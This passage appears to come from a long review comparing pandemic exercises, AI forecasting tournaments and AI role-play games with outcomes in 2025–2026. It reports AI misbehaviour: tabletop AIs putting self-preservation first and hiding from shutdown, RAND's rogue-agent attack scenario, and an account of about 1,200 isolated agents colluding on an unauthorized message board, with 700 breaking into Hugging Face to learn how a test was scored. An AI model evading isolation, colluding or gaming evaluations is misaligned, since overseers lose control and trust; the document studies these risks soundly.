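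Matt Hancock, the health secretary when the pandemic began, told the inquiry that hearing about Cygnus and the board had reassured him. An exercise that uncovers serious weaknesses can therefore make a minister feel safer if he hears that a programme exists but not how little of it is complete. Oliver Dowden, another minister, argued that preparing for a no-deal Brexit had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff. Hallett accepts that this work improved knowledge of supply chains and stocks of medicines, but notes that the Cygnus programme was already going to miss its deadline.

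Secrecy made the problem worse. The Local Government Association, which represents the councils responsible for social care, obtained the Cygnus report only in 2020, after another organisation went to court, and learned of Exercise Alice in the autumn of 2022. Shell's planners had at least tried to reach the managers who made decisions, though their scenarios often failed to do so.

American officials had much less time. HHS finished Crimson Contagion in August 2019 and dated its final report January 2020, the month of the first American case. *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Pulse Uganda, describes an October 2019 draft of the report marked "not to be disclosed". HuffPost, summarising the investigation, wrote that the Trump administration did little about many of the lessons. Nobody could have built a mask industry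 in five months, but settling who was in charge would have been faster and cheaper. HHS had designed the exercise around weaknesses it already knew about from swine flu, Ebola and Zika, so the delay in fixing them had begun long before 2019.

Hallett believes that Britain would have been "far better prepared" if it had acted on its exercises. That is probably true of Exercise Alice, whose actions included expanding tests, but less clear for Exercise Cygnus, which focused on coping with an influenza peak. The best comparison is with South Korea and Taiwan, which built up testing and quarantine systems after real outbreaks of MERS and SARS and used them within weeks in 2020. Britain had only one confirmed SARS case, and its officials had to rely largely on exercises and other countries' experience.

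Her recommendations are meant to make exercises harder to ignore. She wants a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with outside experts challenging its design by asking "what if" questions. Governments would have to publish the findings within three months and an action plan that lists who will do what within six months. Councils, care homes and members of parliament could then see which actions nobody had started, although publication would not pay for laboratories.

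## Forecasting tournaments on AI progress

Forecasters were late to start forecasting COVID-19, but they have been answering questions with set deadlines about artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2021, and many of the outcomes are now known. They mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. In one large tournament, the organisers also had superforecasters and experts debate for months, which tested whether discussion changes how people judge an unfamiliar danger.

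### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some of their questions concerned the next two years, while others asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the stages:

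1. Participants submitted forecasts alone.
2. They joined online teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts, and the two sides debated the questions.
4. Everyone submitted new individual forecasts.

Participants exchanged written reasons with people they mostly knew only by username, so the tournament resembled a very long Delphi panel. Because forecasts about 2100 can't be scored yet, the organisers paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and accurately predicting other participants' forecasts.

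Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not materially change each other's views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 as 6% among experts and 1% among superforecasters. The two groups disagreed most about AI. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because they were not going to be embarrassed by a result soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, which fits this explanation.

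The format may also have kept participants from settling their disagreements. In comments on the institute's announcement, one participant recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time he had forgotten his own reasoning. Another kept wanting to set up calls to resolve disagreements. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is good evidence that slow comment threads don't settle arguments about extinction, but participants might have done better in person.

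About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with only 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and it includes many people worried about AI. The disagreement may therefore have been partly between two communities rather than between specialists and generalists.

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more sharply. The worried group gave AI a 20% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave it 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds about this risk.

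### What had happened by 2025

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The table, based on the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave to four AI results that later happened. The first three are scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
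|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no forecasts, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 1.64 and the experts' is 1.17, both far worse than the 0.5 a forecaster would get by always saying 50%. All four developments count as underrated, since the organisers had asked about each of them.

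*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an earlier case of this mistake, in an experiment that the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, and the superforecasters underestimated it most. By the second year the machine-learning researchers were better calibrated, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt did best.

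Across all 38 questions, however, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million.

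Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that changed slowly. The result combines all subjects, so it doesn't mean that either rule would have predicted the AI results. A forecaster who assumed no change would have done very badly on MATH, and in 2022 there was no trend in AI medals to extend.

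Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain, but the median was still no more accurate than trend extrapolation. Pooling could not remove an error that most forecasters shared, as with the game theorists in Green's experiments.

The institute had hoped the early results would show whose views about extinction deserved more trust. They didn't, because participants who had been more accurate so far were neither more nor less worried about the long run than the others.

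### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the institute started a second project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The panel also has 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. About once a month, participants answer five or six questions, explain their reasoning and compete for accuracy prizes. They don't debate or work in teams, so the panel mainly produces aggregated individual forecasts.

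The experts thought AI would matter a great deal, but most expected much slower progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. The average expert gave a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most resemble a "rapid" scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer.

A separate survey by the AI Digest attracted people who expected more progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the survey's 421 forecasters were mostly junior AI professionals. Half of them thought that by 2030, machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

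The next table compares both groups' forecasts with what happened. Several of the outcomes come from Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Benjamin Todd is on the expert panel and scores his own forecasts along with everyone else's.

| Measure | Forecasters | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Panel experts, mid-2025 | 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
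| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (difficult programming) | Panel experts, late 2025 | 14% in 2026; 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey closed |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | Panel experts, April–May 2026 | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| FrontierMath | AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
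| OSWorld (simple computer use) | AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | AI Digest, for the end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |

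The AI Digest group did well on benchmarks. Its forecasters could also give ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over seven questions, about 77% of these ranges contained it, although only 58% did for revenue. The group's task was easier than the expert panel's in one respect, because it forecast only a year ahead. But the panel's forecasts were also too low over short periods. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the experts' 2030 figure for programming just after they had given it.

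The forecast of task length became outdated almost as quickly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median superforecaster predicted that the best result would be 3.5 hours by the end of December. The survey opened on 20 April, when the best result was 1.5 hours. Eighteen days later, while people were still answering, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

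Superforecasters no longer always expect slower AI progress than experts do. In the same survey, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while the experts said 2030. The institute also repeated a question from nine months earlier about how important AI would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a technology like electricity. Among people who answered both times, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The changes were modest, but the superforecasters moved towards the experts without any debate, apparently because of what they had seen AI do.

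### Why base rates can mislead

Starting from base rates helped forecasters in the Good Judgment Project. If governments in a group of countries have won 60 of their last 100 elections, for example, 60% is a sensible starting estimate for the next one, because voters and electoral rules usually change slowly.

The same habit misled people about mathematics. In August and September 2025, the institute asked its panel when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the experts' median forecast was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Many of those who gave low forecasts pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven in 25 years.

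One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. If that rate stayed constant, the chance of at least one more solution between September 2025 and the end of 2030 would be 1 − e^(−0.04 × 5.3), or about 19%. By the end of 2027 it would be about 9%. The experts' median forecasts were almost the same, though the experts may have arrived at them in other ways.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He also cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

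The base rate accurately described what human mathematicians had done, but it gave little indication of how fast problems would be solved once a new kind of solver was improving every few months. If a problem has a 4% chance of being solved this year and the annual chance stays at 4%, it has an 18% chance of being solved within five years. If the chance doubles each year, to 8%, 16%, 32% and 64%, the five-year chance is 82%, even though the first year is the same.

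The forecasters who gave low probabilities also argued that the prize rules require at least two years between the publication of a solution and the award. This may still improve some of their scores. If the question is about the award itself, "no" could be the correct answer for 2027 even though OpenAI published its solution in 2026.

Forecasters can also use past growth rates instead of past frequencies, but they must then choose a trend. On the METR question, going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours in December means doubling about every seven months. Todd had forecast 6 hours by the end of 2026, and in October he thought AI was on track to reach it.

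In early 2025, however, Todd himself forecast too slow a trend. Progress had sped up the year before, and he didn't know whether it would stay fast or return to the older trend, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the two, which was a reasonable way to handle the uncertainty. He also says he should have treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, because both are a doubling.

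Even an accurate judgement of what AI can do now goes out of date quickly. In 2025 the superforecaster Robert de Neufville wrote that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) writes that this was probably true at the time. In July 2026, however, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark.

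### Developments without a question

The forecasts described so far were answers to specific questions, so the developments in AI that exceeded them were underrated. Omitted developments are harder to find. Someone would have to list the important events in AI since 2022 without looking at the tournament's questions, then check how many the questions covered.

Such a check might find omissions like the one in the panel's survey on AI in science. The survey had questions about the Millennium Prize Problems, the share of scientific papers that use AI, sales of drugs discovered with AI, electricity consumption and AI's cognitive limitations, but none about how many less famous open problems AI would solve. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds. A panellist who expected this could say so in a written explanation, but the panel has no forecasts of it to check. The omission is only partial, since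 anyone who thought AI would probably solve a Millennium problem presumably expected it to solve easier ones too.

Questions can also stop being useful. The AI Digest asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for AI persuasion, but OpenAI then removed persuasion from its framework, so the question had no answer. On FrontierMath, AI was at 94% in September 2026. That leaves little room for further progress on a question meant to last until 2030, so the organisers need something else to measure.

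Panellists can also contribute ideas. They can suggest questions, and in the first three surveys participants wrote 1.7 million words of explanations. Murphy and colleagues use these explanations to understand why people disagree. Searching them for developments that no question covers would produce the kind of ideas a scenario workshop is supposed to produce, without the participants having to meet.

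### In defence of the forecasters

The superforecasters in the persuasion tournament gave low probabilities to four AI results that all happened. They may have made one big mistake, about how quickly language models would improve, rather than four separate ones, because a model that is better at competition mathematics is usually better at exams and reading too. Their forecasts look damning if the results are treated as independent, since the implied chance of all four happening is then about 1 in 32,000 (0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023). If the other three always happened whenever the least likely one did, the chance would be 2.3%. The chance implied by their forecasts is somewhere between these two figures.

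Some benchmarks are also small. A reader of the institute's post on programming noted that the hard set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, but earlier models had together already solved three, so what AI could do improved less than the top score did.

Forecasters sometimes expected too much. Besides climate technology, the AI Digest group overestimated progress on fixing software and the public's concern about technology. Most forecasters expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none. People who predicted very fast progress also made errors. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later revised to about 75%. Todd thinks the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, and that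 what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18 months. This is a rough rule that he worked out after seeing the results.

This defence was stronger in 2025 than it is now. The later misses come from different groups of people and include revenue, which doesn't depend on how anyone designs a test. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. Faster AI progress probably explains all of these errors, so they still don't count as many independent failures. But the panellists who forecast task lengths in April 2026 had seen results exceed expectations for four years, and the experts' median forecast was still only 18 minutes above what METR reported before the survey closed.

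## Role-play exercises about AI futures

Most of the questions about AI that forecasters got wrong were about what it would be able to do. Designers of AI role-play exercises usually decide this in advance and explore how governments and companies would respond. Players might act as the US president, the head of a technology company or an AI system. Designers and players of three such exercises have described them in enough detail to compare some of their expectations with what happened in 2025 and 2026.

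### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising began in 2017 as a free-form role-play among researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2020), Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox argue that the future of AI depends on too many interacting decisions for one expert to think through. They also believe that conflict between players produces more creative ideas. To encourage surprises, they suggest that about one in ten actions should be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening in reality.

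Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, describe 43 games of a more structured version, which they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually 8 to 12 people played. They formed four teams: the US government, the Chinese government and two technology companies, such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years and works like this:

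1. The teams negotiate with each other.
2. Each team chooses two policy actions and decides which AI research to pursue, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep its choices secret.
3. The facilitator works out all the results together, often by rolling dice, and describes the new state of the world.

Players can take almost any policy action, from offering university scholarships to blockading Taiwan. But AI research follows a fixed "technology tree", in which earlier advances unlock later ones, up to AI that changes society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Players can speed up research by recruiting talent or acquiring chips, but the designers decided what could be discovered and roughly how long it would take.

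The facilitators sorted the patterns they remembered into twelve groups. These were some of the main ones:

- Teams used cyberattacks to steal each other's AI secrets, and this often decided who won.
- Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but neglected it in private.
- The American teams formed one bloc and the Chinese teams another. The bloc that was losing often attacked to stop the other from deploying its AI.
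- Governments responded to the problems caused by the last generation of AI while companies were already building the next.
- A few games produced an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke it.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered this choice in almost every game and many of the players worked on AI safety. Some teams agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and the facilitators thought those games tended to go better.

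If teams faced this choice in 40 independent games and had a 7% chance of delaying in each, the chance of seeing no delays would be about one in 18 (0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055). So a delay in the next game looks unlikely. We can infer less about real companies, because teams often reached the final technology on the last turn, when a team that waited would have had no turns left. The lack of delays may be another example of what Rubel calls a game artifact.

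After the early games, the facilitators asked players what had surprised them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not report a count of the answers from the 43 later games, but they recall that thefts of AI secrets often surprised players near the end. Many players also resisted the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. The facilitators themselves became more worried about war between the US and China, and more willing to accept China winning the race if it left Western countries their autonomy.

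These findings rest mainly on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Each listed the patterns separately before comparing notes, which is good practice, but they had already been exchanging lessons for years. There was also no control group of similar people who wrote down how they expected an AI race to go without playing the game, so we can't tell which patterns the players would have predicted anyway.

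### The AI 2027 exercise

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself and far surpasses people by the end of 2027. It has two endings, one much more hopeful than the other. The AI Futures Project, led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario. At the time, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for human-level AI, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

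The project also runs a tabletop exercise based on the scenario. SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, says more than 200 people have taken part. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, describes a game with about a dozen people around a conference table. Adler played the AI, and others played the US president, the president's chief of staff, and a single character representing everyone working on AI safety.

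Each round lasted half an hour and represented a few months. The AI's abilities grew at the pace in AI 2027, so the speed of progress was fixed before the game began. Dice rolls determined the AI's values. In Adler's game, the AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity if it had to choose. Adler notes that he is not a superintelligence, so a real one would probably make better plans than he did.

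*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, written by one of the players, describes another session, in Washington. The AI rebelled so obviously that governments agreed to unplug every server in the world, but the players still lost. The shutdown took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players had also switched off every other AI that might have helped to fight it.

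Designers hope to discover problems like that last one, in which a sensible reaction to one danger made another worse. But the players relied on discussion to judge what a superintelligence could do from a few hidden computers, and decided on that basis that they had lost. They could not learn from the game whether that judgment was right.

### RAND's Day After AGI exercises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. In RAND's exercises, players act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security advisor. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran in 2025.

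Each session takes two hours and has two turns. In the first, someone has attacked self-driving cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States. Twenty-six people are dead in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second, set a week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. The agents have spread around the world and are taking over factories. RAND's researchers wrote both turns in advance, so the players could not influence how capable the AI became.

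Fifty people took part, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts. Smith and colleagues recorded what players needed but lacked, rather than what surprised them. Their greatest unmet need was to know who had attacked. If the attacker was China, players wanted to prepare for a conflict around Taiwan, but if it was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to stop it spreading. They could not easily do both, and they had to start responding before they knew who was responsible.

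The players also wanted to shut down dangerous machines but didn't know which ones to shut down or whether the government could do it. Some thought civilians might have to destroy robots themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment the country needed.

All four groups planned to coordinate with companies and foreign governments in the second turn. Players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised the communications networks they would need. Someone who ran the exercise only once would therefore have had a good chance of missing this problem. That is a reason to collect ideas from several groups, but an equally good reason to collect them from many people working alone.

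Other suggestions were less original. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players faced the spread of a powerful open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. Like the American players, they recommended better protection for critical infrastructure, as security specialists have for decades.

### What players can discover

The main objection to these exercises is that the designers make all the important technical assumptions, such as that there will be a fast-moving AI race or that AI agents will go rogue. Players can discover how people react to these events, but the exercises provide no evidence that the events will happen.

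Supporters can reply that the reactions are the part that is hard for one person to foresee. Avin and colleagues cite Green and Armstrong's experiments in support. This is a good reply, but it holds only if the reactions come from the players and real leaders would react similarly.

In Intelligence Rising, the rules encourage several of the reactions that the facilitators report.

| What the facilitators saw | What the rules do |
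|---|---|
| Governments react too late | Companies' AI products create problems for governments to deal with |
| Teams steal secrets | Teams have a "cyber power" score and can do research in secret |
| Teams break agreements | The facilitator may ask each team in private whether it will cheat |
| Elections distract American leaders | There is a US election every second turn |

Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They still learned something when governments failed to do so, but less than if the players had come up with the idea themselves.

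Other patterns are harder to attribute to the rules. The players representing the Chinese government and a Chinese company often spent most of the game planning together at one table, although the facilitators had introduced them as separate teams and had not told them to cooperate. Their cooperation seems to have come from the players themselves.

China behaved more responsibly than the United States in the games, but this may show how Western players imagine China. Of the 35 in-person games, 21 were in Britain, seven were in the United States and none were in China. The facilitators found that players were less comfortable in Chinese roles than in Western ones. Even American players had trouble switching from playing a Democratic president to playing a Republican one. A real Chinese official might have played China very differently.

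RAND chose its players better in this respect, since some had held senior government posts. Nobody played China, though, so the American side could discuss opening a back channel to Beijing but couldn't learn how Beijing would answer. Facing someone who wants something different seems to be what helped Green's role-players, and RAND's exercise didn't include it.

### How the expectations compare with 2025 and 2026

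RAND's researchers were exploring a possible crisis rather than predicting one, while Kokotajlo and colleagues said they aimed for accuracy. The table includes both kinds of exercise because supporters say both prepare people for what might happen.

| Expectation or scenario | Where it comes from | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI progresses faster than the designers' own estimates | Intelligence Rising, 2019–20 | It did |
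| Large, established companies lead | Intelligence Rising | Two start-ups, OpenAI and Anthropic, were among the leaders, along with Google |
| Several developers reach advanced AI together | Intelligence Rising, by 2024 | The top American companies were at most about two months apart in early 2026 |
| One company leads by three to nine months | AI 2027, April 2025 | It did not |
| A change from a Democratic to a Republican president disrupts AI policy | Intelligence Rising, by 2024 | Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025 |
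| AI agents carry out a deadly worldwide cyberattack | RAND, 2025 | AI agents broke into a company, but the attack was far smaller |

The designers of Intelligence Rising made AI progress in the game faster than they expected it to be in reality, so that players would take rapid change seriously and world politics would still look familiar. This invented pace turned out to be more accurate than their real estimates. The players deserve no credit for that, and it reflects poorly on the designers as forecasters. Playing the game may still have made fast progress easier to imagine, though the facilitators admit that the release of ChatGPT caught them emotionally unprepared.

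Intelligence Rising also came closer than AI 2027 to the actual level of competition. Lifland and Kokotajlo, grading their own AI 2027 scenario, concede that the race was much tighter than they had predicted. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026) gives its imaginary leading company two rivals only a month behind. In Intelligence Rising, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at once, but the last turn gave every team the same deadline, which made a tie more likely.

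The prediction about elections was correct but easy to make. The Republican Party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, so anyone who read the platform could have predicted the same thing without playing a game.

The real event closest to RAND's scenario happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In an August investigation, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored.

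RAND's players were right to worry about rogue agents in computer networks and about how to work out an AI's motives. But the actual motive was much more mundane than the self-preservation that the dice gave Adler's character. Players in these games also couldn't have discovered that hundreds of agents would organise themselves, because nobody played a group of agents. RAND's Baltic war games had a similar gap in their treatment of supplies.

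Outsiders also reacted less dramatically than players did. In the Washington game, governments switched off the world's AI. After the Hugging Face attack, California sued OpenAI, as the Los Angeles Times reported in November. The real attack was much smaller, so this isn't a fair test of what governments would do in a catastrophe. But it suggests that exercises built around catastrophes may be of little use for predicting the smaller incidents that come first.

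Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, also expected AI hacking to scare people before AI bioterrorism did, as he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. The evidence is mixed. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that by February 2026, months before the Hugging Face attack, both OpenAI and Anthropic had moved their models into a higher risk category for biological weapons. Alexander may still be right about what frightened the public, because those decisions concerned a possible harm and the hacking actually happened.

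It is too early to judge the games' pessimism about cooperation. In Intelligence Rising, companies usually cooperated on safety only after a government stepped in. On 30 November 2026, however, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web. Companies would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Four days later, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure was easy to manipulate.

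The games would not lead us to expect a company to propose limits without a government forcing it to. The argument over measurement fits the games better, since Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that agreements need rigorous ways to check compliance. Avin and colleagues also noticed that players cooperated more easily after a major accident. OpenAI's proposal came four months after the Hugging Face attack, though the timing alone doesn't show that the attack led to it. The companies have not announced an agreement, so we can't yet see whether they would keep to one.

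### Kokotajlo's scenarios, alone and with a team

One person can also write a detailed and fairly accurate scenario alone. Kokotajlo did so in 2021 with "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. He published it more than a year before ChatGPT came out.

*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades the 35 predictions that its author found for the first three years.

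| Year | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | 19 | 9 | 7 |

Getting more than half of its predictions completely right is impressive for a story that Kokotajlo offered as only one way the future might go. The share fell from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as we would expect. One of the story's best predictions was how much computing power the largest training run in 2024 would use. Some of its worst were that enthusiasm for AI would begin to fade that year, that chatbots' growth would slow, and that many new factories would relieve the chip shortage.

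One person graded the predictions in about an hour, relying mostly on intuition. Some predictions were vague, such as "The hype is building" in 2022. Each prediction received two points if it was right, one if it was unclear or nearly right, and none if it was wrong. The counts in the table give an average of 1.34. In an earlier report, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 on the same scale, but he was predicting an average of 36 years ahead, so the two scores are weak evidence of who had better judgement.

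Kokotajlo's admirers have sometimes exaggerated his success. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before listing exceptions. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024, but it did so in late 2022. He expected AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but that also happened in 2022. The growth in AI propaganda he expected did not happen. He also mentioned in passing that Kamala Harris was elected president, but she lost in 2024. Nobody seems to have graded other scenarios from 2021 for comparison.

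The grader thought that Kokotajlo's predictions about technology were generally more accurate than those about society. This somewhat supports the designers' claim that one person finds reactions hardest to foresee, but it doesn't show that a game would have done better. To find out, someone would have needed to run a role-play in 2021 and record what the players expected from governments, companies and the public.

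AI 2027 doesn't settle the question either. Its five authors used war games as well as trends, expert feedback and Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI. Nobody wrote a version without the war games, so we don't know what the games added. The two scenarios also cover different years, and different people graded them.

The team's predictions for 2025 had mixed results. Its members correctly expected AI personal assistants to struggle to find many users, and their forecast of $18 billion a year for OpenAI's revenue was close to the actual figure of about $20 billion. They expected software-fixing AI to reach 85% on a standard test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. They also thought AI products would no longer cause incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024. Lifland and Kokotajlo list as a possible exception the time xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", though users had partly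 prompted it.

More recent evidence looks better for the scenario. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead estimated in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was progressing about 70% to 90% as fast as AI 2027 had predicted, up from 65% in the February grading. In the scenario, the leading company's yearly revenue also reaches $55 billion by 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue had passed $100 billion by July, so at least one of them must have been close to or above $55 billion.

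Six days after AI 2027 came out, a reviewer at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute improved on parts of it without playing a game. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) predicted slightly slower progress, worse information security, more rogue agents and less concern for safety. The prediction of slower progress looks right, and the Hugging Face attack fits the one about rogue agents. The prediction about safety is harder to judge, given the companies' recent proposals. The reviewer had a detailed scenario to disagree with, which is a great advantage over starting from nothing.

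## Attempts to combine scenarios, games and probability forecasts

The designers of AI role-plays set the pace of progress, and AI forecasters answered only questions that other people had written. Since 2020 several organisations have tried to combine the two approaches by using scenarios to choose the questions and forecasters to estimate how likely each answer is. They have some evidence that asking a crowd can predict a scenario's warning signs better than extrapolating a trend, but they have barely tested whether those signs correctly indicate which scenario is unfolding.

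### Scenarios supply the questions

Scoblic and Tetlock proposed combining scenarios with probability forecasts in October 2020. They think scenarios give too wide a view of the future and forecasts give one that is too narrow. A forecaster can estimate the chance that Vladimir Putin gives up power within two years, but a policymaker also wants to know what his departure would mean for relations with the United States. Larger questions like this are too vague to score, so forecasters can't answer them directly. Even the best forecasters also do little better than chance on events three to five years away.

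In "A Better Crystal Ball," J. Peter Scoblic and Philip Tetlock propose question clusters, which are sets of short-term questions whose answers give early signs of a long-term scenario. For RAND's "triumphant China" scenario for 2050, they suggest asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023, and when its international television network would overtake Voice of America among African viewers. They argue that one rising forecast should not settle the debate over China's future, but that if all of them moved the same way, the United States might want to rethink its strategy.

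Intelligence agencies already used lists of warning signs. In the early 1960s, American analysts listed actions, such as large troop manoeuvres, that might come before an attack by the Soviet Union and its allies. Scoblic and Tetlock see two problems with such lists. People who have imagined a scenario are quick to see evidence for it, and they are poor at recognising which events matter. A study of nearly two million State Department cables from the 1970s found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of what they were reporting. Axios' *A new science of prediction* (2020) raised the same problem with the new proposal.

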